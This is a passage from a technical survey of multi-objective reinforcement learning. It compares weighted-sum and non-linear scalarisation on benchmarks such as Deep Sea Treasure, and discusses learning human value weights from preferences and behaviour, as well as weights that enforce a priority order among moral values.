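The most popular of these problems is Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and his co-authors designed. An agent steers a submarine across a grid until it reaches one of ten treasures, which ends the episode. Each step costs one unit of time, and the more valuable treasures lie farther away. In the concave version, the shortest routes have these return vectors at γ = 0.9:

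| Treasure | Steps | Return vector (treasure, time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1.00, −1.00) |
| 2 | 3 | (1.62, −2.71) |
| 3 | 5 | (1.97, −4.10) |
| 5 | 7 | (2.66, −5.22) |
| 8 | 8 | (3.83, −5.70) |
| 16 | 9 | (6.89, −6.13) |
| 24 | 13 | (6.78, −7.46) |
| 50 | 14 | (12.71, −7.71) |
| 74 | 17 | (13.71, −8.33) |
| 124 | 19 | (18.61, −8.65) |

Only the nearest and farthest treasures are supported, because all the others lie below the line segment between them. A weighted sum selects the nearest treasure when the weight on treasure is below about 0.30 and the farthest when it is above. Without discounting, all ten routes are Pareto-optimal, but at γ = 0.9 the treasure worth 16 dominates the one worth 24, leaving nine on the front.

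An agent that may randomise does not need the treasures in between. Choosing between the nearest and farthest treasures with a fair coin gives an average return of about (9.8, −4.8), which beats the treasure worth 16 on both objectives. For each of the other intermediate treasures, some mixture of the two extremes also dominates it. Deep Sea Treasure is therefore evidence against weighted sums only if the policy must be deterministic or if each dive matters individually.

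The hypervolume is one of two common measures for scoring a set of policies. It is the volume of the region that lies above a fixed, poor reference point and that at least one policy matches or beats on every objective. With two objectives, it is an area. In the car trip, with a reference point of (−2.5, −2.5), the city and highway routes together cover an area of 0.67. Adding the bypass, the unsupported route, raises it to 0.715.

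The other measure, inverted generational distance (IGD), needs a known front $F$. It averages the distance from each point on the front to the nearest point in the set $S$ that the algorithm found:

$$\text{IGD} = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{\mathbf{f} \in F} \, \min_{\mathbf{v} \in S} \, \left\| \mathbf{f} - \mathbf{v} \right\|$$

A lower inverted generational distance (IGD) is better. For the three fixed routes, finding only the city and highway routes gives an IGD of 0.11, and finding all three gives 0. Hypervolume mostly rewards finding the extremes, so an algorithm can have a high hypervolume even if it misses every solution in a concave region of the Pareto front.

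### Why a non-linear score is harder to learn

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. With several objectives, the agent stores a vector of estimates for each state and action, and uses the scalarisation function to decide which action is best.

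The update relies on the Bellman equation, which fails for most non-linear scores because the best next action can depend on what the agent has already collected. Suppose again that the score is the smaller of two totals. On the first step, chance gives the agent either (3, 0) or (0, 3). On the second, the agent chooses among three rewards, and it happens to have received (3, 0):

| Second reward | Score of the second step alone | Total | Score of the total |
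|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | (6, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | (3, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (4, 1) | 1 |

An agent that considers only future rewards takes (1, 1) and ends with a score of 1. To get 3, it has to remember the first reward and choose the opposite one.

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) explain in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* that the usual repair is to add a summary of past rewards to the state. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that discounts rewards must also know the time. Suppose γ = 0.5, the running total is (1, 0), and the agent can finish with a reward of either (0, 4) or (1, 3). If the discount has reached 0.5, the totals are (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5), so (1, 3) is better. If it has reached 0.125,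 they are (1, 0.5) and (1.125, 0.375), so (0, 4) is better. The right action depends on the time even though the agent's place and running total are the same in both cases.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that the computation this larger state space requires can be manageable. Their Bellman equation includes the time and the accumulated reward, and they round the reward to a grid so that only finitely many cases remain. For smooth utility functions and a fixed number of objectives, their algorithm comes as close as the designer chooses to the best expected utility (ESR) in pseudopolynomial time, meaning the running time grows polynomially with the sizes of the numbers involved. The guarantee does not cover sharp thresholds, where a tiny rounding error can change the utility greatly.

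### Pareto Q-learning

Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé proposed a different way out in 2014. Their algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, doesn't score anything while it learns. For each state and action it stores two things: the average immediate reward vector, and a set of return vectors that the agent could still obtain from the next state. A smaller version of the treasure hunt, without discounting, shows the steps:

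1. From the start, the agent can dive at once for (1, −1), or sail on for (0, −1) and reach open water. From open water it can go to a near treasure for (2, −1), a wreck for (1, −2) or a far treasure for (8, −4).
2. The agent tries these actions and collects the three return vectors available in open water. It deletes the wreck, because the near treasure dominates it, and keeps {(2, −1), (8, −4)}.
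3. It passes this set back to the start and adds the cost of sailing on to each member, which gives {(2, −2), (8, −5)}.
4. It merges this set with the immediate dive and deletes any dominated vectors. None are dominated here, so the start has the set {(1, −1), (2, −2), (8, −5)}.
5. After training, the user picks a vector, say (2, −2). The agent sails on, subtracts the (0, −1) it has just received, and looks for the action in open water that promises the remaining (2, −1).

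No weights would select (2, −2), but the algorithm keeps it because nothing dominates it. Subtracting rewards in step 5 gives the agent the memory that a non-linear preference requires. During training, the agent still needs a way to choose which actions to try, such as comparing the hypervolumes of their sets. The algorithm can need a lot of storage, because it keeps a set of vectors for each state-action pair and these sets can become large.

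### The three methods compared

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared Pareto Q-learning with Q-learning under linear and Chebyshev scalarisation. The two scalarised methods learn one policy per run, so Shah and Jeewa trained each of them with 11 weight settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and pooled the results. Each run on the concave Deep Sea Treasure lasted 400,000 steps, and they averaged the results over ten repetitions:

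| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume | IGD | Steps until results levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 | 4.123 | 150,000 per setting |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 3.611 | 150,000 per setting |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.137 | 60,000 |
| All ten treasures | 10 | 801.84 | 0 | |

The linear method found the nearest and farthest treasures, the only ones any weighted sum could find. Shah and Jeewa say that training many settings for so few solutions wastes computing time, and they are right for this front, where four of the 11 settings lead to the nearest treasure and seven to the farthest. The two extremes alone give 97% of the full hypervolume, so IGD shows the failure much more clearly.

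Pareto Q-learning recovered the entire discounted front. It missed only the treasure worth 24, which the treasure worth 16 dominates at γ = 0.9. It also used far less experience, because the other methods had to learn 11 times.

The Chebyshev result is harder to explain by geometry. The method's third solution was usually the treasure worth 3, and in some runs the one worth 2 or 74. If the agent had known the exact returns, the 11 settings would have selected seven different treasures with a negligible offset to the reference point, and still five with the offset of 4 that Shah and Jeewa added. In practice the size of the offset hardly affected what the agent found, which suggests that learning was the obstacle. The agent scored only the estimated future return at each state and ignored the time already spent, which is the memory problem described above. Both scalarised methods also lost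 solutions they had found earlier in training.

The ranking reversed in a second test, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal and the true front is unknown. Shah and Jeewa used 64 weight settings for 800,000 steps each. The linear method reached a hypervolume of 71.38, against 49 for Chebyshev, and found more solutions (12 against 9 in their table of results, 14 against 11 in their discussion). It was still finding new ones after 600,000 steps, while Chebyshev had stopped at about 400,000. There were too many states and actions to run Pareto Q-learning. The linear method mostly collected red circles, while Chebyshev tended to balance the other two shapes, so neither set of solutions could replace the other. Chebyshev's ability to reach every point in principle mattered little here compared with the linear method's ease of learning.

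### When averages mislead the agent

Vamplew and colleagues identify a problem that can arise even in tiny environments, which they call value function interference. It arises because Q-learning stores only the average of the return vectors that follow an action. Their example has three objectives and the utility function

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = 2v_1 - v_2 v_3.$$

One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. A second action always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. A user who cares about each outcome should take the first action. But the agent learns the average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so it prefers the second action. Vamplew and colleagues trained agents 100 times with each of many settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one of the runs ended with the wrong action.

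Interference can also occur when nothing in the environment is random. In another test, the first step leads to a state with two actions that give the same two vectors, (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). Both have a utility of 9, so a standard agent alternates between them at random. Its estimate for the first step drifts towards the average of the two vectors, and it switches to an alternative worth only 7. Always breaking ties in favour of the same action avoided this mistake in almost 30% of all runs, but did not eliminate it, because the preferred action can also change while the estimates are still settling. Breaking the tie by lowering one reward by 0.0001 let almost every run succeed.

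Weighted sums are immune to this form of interference. If two vectors tie under a weighted sum, so does every average of them.

Non-linear scores are also more sensitive to errors in the estimated returns. Vamplew and colleagues tested this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a mixed front, where only four of the ten Pareto-optimal policies are supported. They gave the agent the true return vectors, added errors and checked which policy it chose. Adding the same amount to every estimate never changed the choice under a weighted sum. It changed some choices under Chebyshev scalarisation with a fixed reference point and, as the amount grew, nearly all of them under a threshold rule that maximises treasure within a time limit. With a limit of 13 steps, for example, an overestimate of 2.5 makes a 14-step policy look acceptable and moves it from eighth to first in the ranking.

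When the errors varied between policies, the weighted sum also made mistakes, though far fewer than the threshold rule. Chebyshev scalarisation chose wrongly more often than the weighted sum, but for larger errors its mistakes lost slightly less utility, relative to the worst possible choice. Ding and colleagues explain that a small error under a threshold rule can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Under a weighted sum, a small error can reverse the agent's choice only if the two options are almost equally good, so the loss is no larger than the error.

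### A threshold on the average

Under SER, the average vector is the right thing to learn, so interference of the first kind does no harm. Ding and colleagues show that the agent can still fail for another reason. In their test problem, Space Traders, a ship makes a delivery to another planet and returns. On each leg it can take an indirect route that always succeeds, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time but succeeds 85% of the time. The user wants the fastest plan with an overall success rate of at least 88%.

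The best deterministic plan is to go out directly and come back indirectly. But once an agent has reached the other planet, the direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the 88% target, so the agent takes it because it is faster. This choice ignores the ships that never got that far. Since the agent will always return directly, it can meet the target only by going out indirectly, which is slower than the best plan and has the same 90% success rate.

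The standard algorithm learned the best plan in one of 20 runs. Its preferred plan kept changing during training, and some runs ended with a plan that missed the target. Gradually reducing the learning rate to zero removed this instability, but all 20 runs then settled on the same wrong plan.

Ding and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the rewards. With a penalty of −1 for a lost ship and an adjusted target, all 20 runs found the best plan. The running total now reflected the risk the ship had taken on the way out. But when they inserted another stage into the outward trip, which delayed the penalty, the agent returned to the wrong plan. They also gave the agent its average return over all episodes and the frequency with which it reached each state. With these statistics and a decaying learning rate, it found the best plan in all 20 runs of the original problem.

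### Softer alternatives to a threshold

Many of these failures come from sharp corners in the utility function. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, propose functions that protect the worst-off objective without a sharp cutoff. Their most successful function scores a change of $x$ in each objective as $\ln(1+x)$ if $x$ is positive and $1 - e^{-x}$ if $x$ is negative, then adds the scores, so gains have diminishing returns while losses grow exponentially worse. An action that gains 2 on one objective and loses 2 on another scores 1.10 − 6.39 = −5.29, so the agent would rather do nothing, whereas an equally weighted sum scores both options 0.

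In tests in small environments, an agent had to complete a task without side effects, such as leaving broken bottles behind. An agent using the function learned faster than one using an existing threshold method on three of four tasks and performed equally well after training. It also coped better when the scale of the objectives changed. The function penalizes large losses heavily but not infinitely, so it is a compromise between a fixed exchange rate and a strict priority.

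### Neural networks

Tables of estimates are impractical for robots with continuous movements, so engineers use neural networks. A common training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and others less likely. To keep training stable, a clipping rule removes any further benefit from changing an action's probability once it has moved past a limit, set at 20% in the experiments described next.

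Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried four ways of making PPO non-linear, and each failed for a related reason:

- A smooth maximum of the training objectives put nearly all the weight on one objective when it was sharp, causing erratic updates. When it was gentle, it behaved like a weighted sum.
- A bonus for being far below a known good policy distorted the advantages, because the bonus was the same for every action in a state and so could not indicate which action to take.
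- Weights inversely proportional to each objective's margin above its worst level, as in Nash's theory of bargaining, magnified errors. If the true margin is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, the weight doubles.
- A hybrid that was non-linear only where clipping was inactive changed the weights abruptly whenever clipping switched on or off.

They attribute the failures to PPO's clipping limit, which suits advantages with a steady scale, because non-linear functions keep changing that scale. They describe the failures without giving scores, so this evidence is weaker than their main experiments.

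Those experiments keep the weighted sum but change when the algorithm applies it. Most methods combine the advantages first and clip afterwards. Suppose an action has advantages of +1 and −0.9 on two objectives with equal weights, and training has already raised its probability by more than 20%. The combined advantage is +0.05, so clipping blocks any further change. If the algorithm instead clips each objective separately before applying the weights, it blocks the +1 but keeps the −0.9, so it pushes the action's probability down with a strength of 0.45.

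On a simulated humanoid robot that trades speed against energy, late weighting achieved a hypervolume of 376,000, compared with 150,000 for combining first. Ambadkar and colleagues conclude that much of the poor performance attributed to weighted sums came from the training method. In their example, late weighting discourages an action whose combined advantage is slightly positive, so it is not a pure weighted sum. The final method also includes a term that makes the policy respond to different weights. On the humanoid, both this term and late weighting were needed to avoid collapsing to a single solution.

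These results fit the theory that weighted sums are enough when policies may randomise, as PPO policies do during training. Ambadkar and colleagues accept that on Deep Sea Treasure their method would find only the extreme solutions.

Others have tried to make Chebyshev scalarisation work with neural networks. Its score depends only on the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, so training improves one objective at a time and switches abruptly when another falls behind. The smooth version replaces the maximum with

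$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{w_i (p_i - V_i)}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the reference point and lower figures are better. A small μ gives nearly the original rule, and a large one nearly a weighted sum. In the car trip, with each shortfall divided by its range, this gives:

| | μ = 0.1 | μ = 1 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1.000 | 1.313 | 7.444 |
| Bypass | 0.650 | 1.258 | 7.494 |

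The smooth rule selects the bypass until μ reaches about 2. Beyond that, it does not select the bypass, and neither does a weighted sum. At μ = 0.1, 78% of the training signal for the bypass goes to sustainability, the objective on which it does worse. At μ = 1, the signal is split nearly evenly between the two objectives.

Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, argue that no fixed μ suits all of training, because the agent's returns keep changing. Their controller lowers μ as training proceeds and raises it again when improving one objective would damage another. They tested it on a ground robot that must search an area quickly while staying out of sight, and on quadrotors avoiding moving obstacles. They report that the adaptive version reliably finds policies in concave regions that linear methods cannot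 reach and where training with a fixed non-linear rule is unstable.

The smooth maximum that failed for Ambadkar and colleagues has the same mathematical form, but its setting is fixed rather than changing. Ambadkar and colleagues also apply it to PPO's clipped objectives, whereas Murillo-González and colleagues apply it to returns rescaled to between 0 and 1. The failure may therefore be due to where and how Ambadkar and colleagues used the function, and it does not rule out non-linear training with PPO in general.

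### Fronts made to order

Deep Sea Treasure has a concave front because its designers placed the treasures that way. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this approach. Its agent distributes a city's limited resources among competing demands, and the test's designer can define the objectives with almost any formula to produce fronts that are smooth and convex, split into several pieces, or repeatedly dented. Such tests can show whether an algorithm copes with a given shape, but not how often conflicts between real human values have that shape.

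The dents in the fronts do matter in these problems, because the evaluation runs each policy deterministically and scores the allocation it ends with, so the agent cannot average two extreme budgets by choosing between them at random. Jiang, Wang and colleagues therefore train PPO with smooth Chebyshev scalarisation to approximate the non-convex fronts. A single network takes the user's weights as input and has to produce a suitable allocation for any weights without retraining.

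They add two measures because hypervolume can hide unreliable behaviour when a few excellent allocations make up for many poor ones. The first is the share of the agent's allocations that none of its others dominate. The second is how well the results follow the user's priorities, so that more weight on an objective leads to more of it. On large problems, networks designed for graphs covered much more of the front than ordinary ones, but they were worse at matching individual priorities. A planner who asks for more weight on congestion may therefore receive an efficient budget that does little about it.

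## Experiments with simulated agents: learning and setting the weights

The tests on small problems compare ways of combining rewards that the designer already has. When the objectives are human values, someone first has to obtain the rewards and the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn them from data in two steps. Value grounding learning estimates one reward function for each value, and value system identification then estimates the weight a particular agent gives each value. The steps are independent, so a designer could take the grounding from a questionnaire and still learn the weights from behaviour.

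### Learning what a value means

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not use it for the grounding, because behaviour reveals too little. If a person always chooses action *a* over *b* and *c*, any reward that ranks *a* first fits the evidence, so there is no way to tell how *b* compares with *c*. That comparison may matter later for an agent whose other values rule out *a*.

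Instead, they use comparisons between pairs of trajectories, one value at a time. For each pair, an expert supplies a number $y$ between 0 and 1 that says how much better the first trajectory τ serves the value than the second trajectory τ′. The number follows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}$$

Here $A$ is the alignment with the value. In the car trip, the city scores −2.0 on sustainability and the highway −1.2, so comparing the city with the highway gives $y = 0.31$. The city is slightly better on efficiency, which gives $y = 0.57$. A tie gives 0.5. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat $y$ as an exact measure of the strength of the preference, whereas most researchers read it as the probability that someone prefers the first option.

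A neural network estimates the reward for each step, adds up the rewards along both trajectories and puts the totals into the same formula to get a prediction $p$. Training then reduces the average of

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

which is smallest when $p = y$ for every pair.

Strengths carry more information than plain answers. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = A(\tau) - A(\tau'),$$

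so the figure of 0.31 reveals that the city is 0.8 worse than the highway. If a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, a network that fits the data perfectly gets every total right up to one added constant, which affects no ranking. The plain answer that the highway is cleaner fits scores of −2.0 and −1.2, but it fits −20 and −12 just as well.

If the network gets the scale of one value wrong, the effect is the same as changing that value's units. Suppose it learns an efficiency reward half its true size, while the sustainability reward is correct. A driver with true weights of 0.75 for efficiency and 0.25 for sustainability would then appear to have weights of about 0.86 and 0.14, because behaviour depends only on the product of each weight and its reward.

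Experts may be unable to give such precise strengths. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that experts could instead rate each trajectory on a scale, and the designer could put the ratings into the formula. For example, ratings of 4 and 2 give $y = 0.88$. The rating scale then determines the size of the reward, so experts who rated sustainability out of ten and efficiency out of five would probably make sustainability look more important than it is.

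In the best case, the method needs very little data. If the reward is a weighted sum of $p$ known features of each step, comparisons among $p + 1$ well-chosen trajectories are enough to determine it. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the reward has this form or which trajectories to choose, and the experiments use thousands of comparisons.

### Inferring weights from behaviour

For the second step, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do use inverse reinforcement learning, in a version called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that an agent takes better options more often, but not always. If the environment involves no chance, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its score. The algorithm works as follows:

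1. It starts with arbitrary weights.
2. It computes the random policy that an agent with these weights would follow.
3. It computes how often this policy takes each action in each state, $\hat\mu(s,a)$, and compares the result with the real agent's frequencies, $\mu(s,a)$.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and returns to step 2.

With a learning rate λ, the adjustment is

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \lambda \sum_{s,a} \left(\hat\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\right) \mathbf{R}(s,a).$$

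Multiplying frequencies by rewards gives returns, so the sum is the difference between two return vectors. If the real agent achieves more of a value than the current weights predict, the weight on that value goes up.

A driver might go through the city on half of her trips and take the highway on the rest. With equal weights of 0.5, the model predicts that she goes through the city 44% of the time. Her trips are therefore a little faster and use a little more fuel than predicted, so the algorithm raises the weight on efficiency and lowers the weight on sustainability. If the weights must sum to 1, the model predicts an even split only when the efficiency weight is 8/11.

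This precision is possible because the driver is inconsistent. If she always took the city route, an algorithm based on the assumption that she always chose the best route could narrow her efficiency weight only to 8/11 or more.

### Weights recovered: the firefighters

The first test uses the high-rise fire, in which a firefighter weighs professionalism against proximity. The problem has 1,200 states and seven actions, and each trajectory lasts 50 steps. The professionalism score for evacuating people falls by 0.2 with each level of fire intensity. Finding out more about the building scores 1 on professionalism and −0.5 on proximity. An action that incapacitates the firefighter scores −1 on both.

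The grounding is hard to learn because the rewards depend on combinations of circumstances. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained the networks on 10,000 comparisons for each value. They then checked whether the learned rewards ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories the same way as the true rewards. Under six sets of weights, the rankings matched for 98.7% to 99.5% of the pairs.

Next, they simulated six agents, with professionalism weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Given the true rewards, the algorithm recovered the weights to three decimal places. With the learned rewards, no weight was off by more than 0.002. The learned weights and rewards together predicted over 99% of each agent's preferences between random trajectories. From the agents' behavior alone, the algorithm learned to rank even options they would rarely choose, which goes beyond imitation.

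These agents make the task easy in two ways. Their policies are random in just the way the algorithm assumes, so every change in the weights slightly changes the probability of each action. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also gave the algorithm the agents' actual policies instead of a sample of their behaviour. An observer of real firefighters would have to estimate how often they take each action in each state from a limited number of fires, and many of the 1,200 states might never occur.

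### Same routes, different weights: Shanghai

The second test uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Simulated drivers travel to a fixed destination and care about sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). Each segment's costs depend on its length and road type, and fast roads are less comfortable. The rewards are simple functions of these costs, so the networks learned them almost perfectly and ranked every test pair correctly.

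The algorithm also reproduced the drivers' behaviour. For all ten sets of weights, the learned policy visited each road segment exactly as often as the original. But the learned weights were sometimes quite different from the original ones. For a driver with weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, the algorithm learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, which wrongly suggest that the driver cares about fuel.

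Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain this by the correlation between fuel use and travel time. If fuel were exactly $k$ times travel time on every segment, the two terms in the weighted sum would merge:

$$w_{\text{sust}} \times \text{fuel} + w_{\text{eff}} \times \text{time} = \left(k\,w_{\text{sust}} + w_{\text{eff}}\right) \times \text{time}$$

Only the sum in brackets would affect the driver's choices, and any split that left the sum unchanged would produce the same routes. In the simulated network the correlation is imperfect, but it is strong enough for the weights on the two values to replace each other over a wide range. The results for three drivers who all give comfort a third of the weight show this:

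| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Average sustainability | Average comfort | Average efficiency | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | −6.80 | −8.99 | −4.82 | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | −6.80 | −8.99 | −4.82 | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | −6.77 | −9.06 | −4.81 | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) |

The first driver ignores fuel and the third ignores time, but their trips are almost the same on average. The algorithm recovers the weight on comfort fairly well because comfort conflicts with the other two values. Even without comfort, time and fuel hardly conflict. A driver who cares only about time burns 2.4% more fuel on average than one who cares only about fuel, and the fuel-only driver's trips take 1% longer.

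Unlike the firefighters, who choose at random, the drivers always take the best route. A range of weights therefore fits their behaviour equally well, which probably adds to the problem.

The wrong weights do no harm if the goal is to predict which routes people take on the same roads, but they matter if the designer wants to explain the driver's priorities or use them elsewhere. Suppose the driver's usual road scores −1 for time and −2 for fuel, and a new, equally comfortable road scores −1.1 and −1, so it takes 10% longer but uses half the fuel. The first driver in the table would ignore the new road because it is slower and the driver gives fuel no weight. An agent with the learned weights would switch, because its total scores, leaving out comfort, would be −0.74 for the usual road and −0.64 for the new one.

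The experiment provides some evidence of this. The learned weights predicted 95% of the first driver's preferences between random pairs of routes, the lowest figure for any of the ten drivers. The errors concern routes that the driver would not take, so comparing behaviour does not reveal them. Asking the driver to compare a fast route that wastes fuel with a slow route that saves it would expose the mistake at once, even if neither route is worth taking. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose future work on active learning, in which the algorithm chooses what to ask.

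### Sorting a society into groups

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* introduces SVSL-P, which learns a society's shared grounding and each group's weights, and trains a policy for each group.

Each agent compares pairs of trajectories, first with respect to each value and then overall. The answers state only which trajectory is better, or that they are equally good. They do not fix the scale of the rewards, so the weights are harder to interpret than in the single-agent study. The researchers judge the results mainly by three other measures:

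- Coherence is the share of comparisons on a single value where the learned reward agrees with the agents.
- Representativeness is the share of an agent's overall preferences that its group's weights predict, averaged over agents.
- Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. A low figure suggests that the method has split one group into two.

To balance representativeness against conciseness, the method minimises

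$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}},$$

and it gives coherence priority over both, since weights on badly learned values would mean little.

The method repeatedly assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict that agent's preferences, then adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the new groups better. This can get stuck in a mediocre solution, so at first the method keeps several candidate solutions, occasionally makes random changes to one and discards the worst. It also merges groups if none of their weights differ by more than 0.05.

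While it trains the policies, the method regularly collects new comparisons from some of the agents, using pairs of trajectories from the latest training runs. An older method, which the team published in 2025 in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, shows why this is needed. It learns the grounding and the groups from a fixed set of comparisons. In the firefighter problem it predicted 91.5% of the agents' preferences, but the policies trained on its rewards were so poor that their hypervolume was zero. A policy in training can reach situations that the original comparisons do not cover, where the learned rewards can be badly wrong.

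The researchers tested SVSL-P on a smaller version of the firefighter problem and on the Multivalued Car problem, in which a car drives through a grid of roads to its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumps (comfort). To create the agents, they trained policies on the true rewards with 50 evenly spaced sets of weights and kept the sets that produced distinct points on the Pareto front. This left five sets for the firefighter problem and 14 for the car problem. They created three agents per set for the firefighters and two per set for the car, giving societies of 15 and 28 agents.

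The main comparison is with PbMORL, a method that Mu, Luan and Jia published in 2024. PbMORL was not designed to find groups, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced weights and assigned each agent to the set that fitted best. On agents' preferences that the methods had not seen in training, the results were:

| | Firefighters: PbMORL | Firefighters: SVSL-P | Car: PbMORL | Car: SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
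| Representativeness | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Lowest coherence for any value | 0.863 | 0.951 | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Hypervolume of the groups' policies, relative to training on the true rewards | 77% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

SVSL-P found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, while PbMORL typically used only two. In the car problem, SVSL-P summarised 14 sets of weights in four to six groups and still predicted the agents' preferences slightly better than PbMORL, which used more groups. But SVSL-P's learned reward for comfort agreed with the agents on only 75% of comparisons, so a group's weight on "comfort" is partly a weight on something else.

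SVSL-P also uses queries that people could realistically answer, since they concern only each agent's own preferences and own understanding of each value. PbMORL may require a judgment of which trajectory is better under any set of weights, including weights that nobody in the society holds.

The policies are less accurate than the predictions. In the firefighter problem, only 47.1% of the groups' weights from SVSL-P led to policies exactly on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. Most of the others were close. The largest loss in weighted score from using the groups' policies instead of the true front averaged 0.17 for SVSL-P and 1.24 for PbMORL. In some runs, two groups with different weights and different preferences between trajectories ended up with the same policy. The researchers ask whether such groups should be merged. That depends on the purpose, because the groups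 need only one policy in this environment but might need two in another.

### Agents that fit the model by design

Every simulated agent in these studies calculates a weighted sum. The experiments show that the algorithms can recover weights, or something equivalent, when weights exist. They provide no evidence that people's values are linear.

The agents in the society study make the test easier still. The researchers took the agents' weights from policies on the front that weighted sums can find, so no agent prefers an unsupported option. All members of a society also share the same grounding, so the experiments do not test how the method performs when people disagree about what comfort or safety means.

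A driver who wants every trip to be balanced, and therefore always takes the bypass, would be a harder case. No weights make the bypass the best route, but the algorithm would still return some, and they would look as precise as any other driver's. They would wrongly predict that this driver usually takes another route. Comparing visit frequencies would reveal the error, because no adjustment of the weights could eliminate the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. In the published experiments, this gap shrinks to almost nothing, as it should for linear agents. With data from real people, a remaining gap would suggest that a weighted sum is the wrong model, but it could also mean that the list of values is incomplete or that people make mistakes.

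The team has applied the approach to real data only for one-off choices. They tested the 2025 method, which works with comparisons between single options, on a real-world dataset. MOMDPs address sequential decisions, where an action now affects the options available later. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that experiments with real data on such decisions have yet to be carried out, and that it is unclear how far their simulated results generalise.

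They also suggest ways to relax the linear model. A neural network could replace the weighted sum, but nobody could then read a person's priorities from it. They consider it more promising to learn several sets of weights and the conditions under which each applies. A driver might put efficiency first on open roads and sustainability first in densely populated areas. This would keep the weights readable, but the algorithm would have to work out from behaviour when the priorities change. Even a single set of weights is already hard to identify when values are correlated.

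### Choosing weights that enforce an order

A designer who already knows which values should take priority must still find weights that produce the right behaviour. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) compute such weights for moral values ranked in a strict order. They count the agent's own task as one of the values, called achievement, and require at least one moral value to rank above it, on the principle that the end does not justify the means.

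They call a policy ethical if it is the best one in the lexicographic order. An agent could learn such a policy with a specialised algorithm, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer to do the difficult work in advance, so that any standard algorithm for a single reward can learn it. Their method has three steps:

1. It computes the policies that are best for some set of positive weights, using multi-objective reinforcement learning.
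2. It picks the ethical policy from this set by comparing the return vectors value by value, in order of priority.
3. It computes weights that make the ethical policy the best one.

The third step uses linear programming. The requirement that the ethical policy with return vector $\mathbf{V}^*$ outscores a rival with return vector $\mathbf{V}$ is

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^* > \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V},$$

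which is linear in the weights. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that rewards cost the designer something, so among the weights that work they look for those with the smallest total reward, and this total is linear in the weights too.

They prove that in every finite MOMDP there are positive weights for which every optimal policy is ethical. For two values, a large enough weight on the higher one is sufficient, as in the earlier argument about strict priorities. The proof extends this to more values by induction. If safety comes before achievement and achievement before comfort, the designer first finds weights that combine achievement and comfort into one reward in the right order. This leaves two rewards, safety and the combined one, and the two-value argument applies again. The best policy in a lexicographic order is therefore always supported, so the search in the first step always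 finds it.

Their small example has one state, four actions and three values. The third value has the highest priority, followed by the first and then the second. The last column adds another set of weights that also works:

| Action | Rewards | Score with weights (10, 1, 100) | Score with weights (3, 1, 4) | Score with weights (1, 1, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4, −1) | −46 | 15 | 8.75 |
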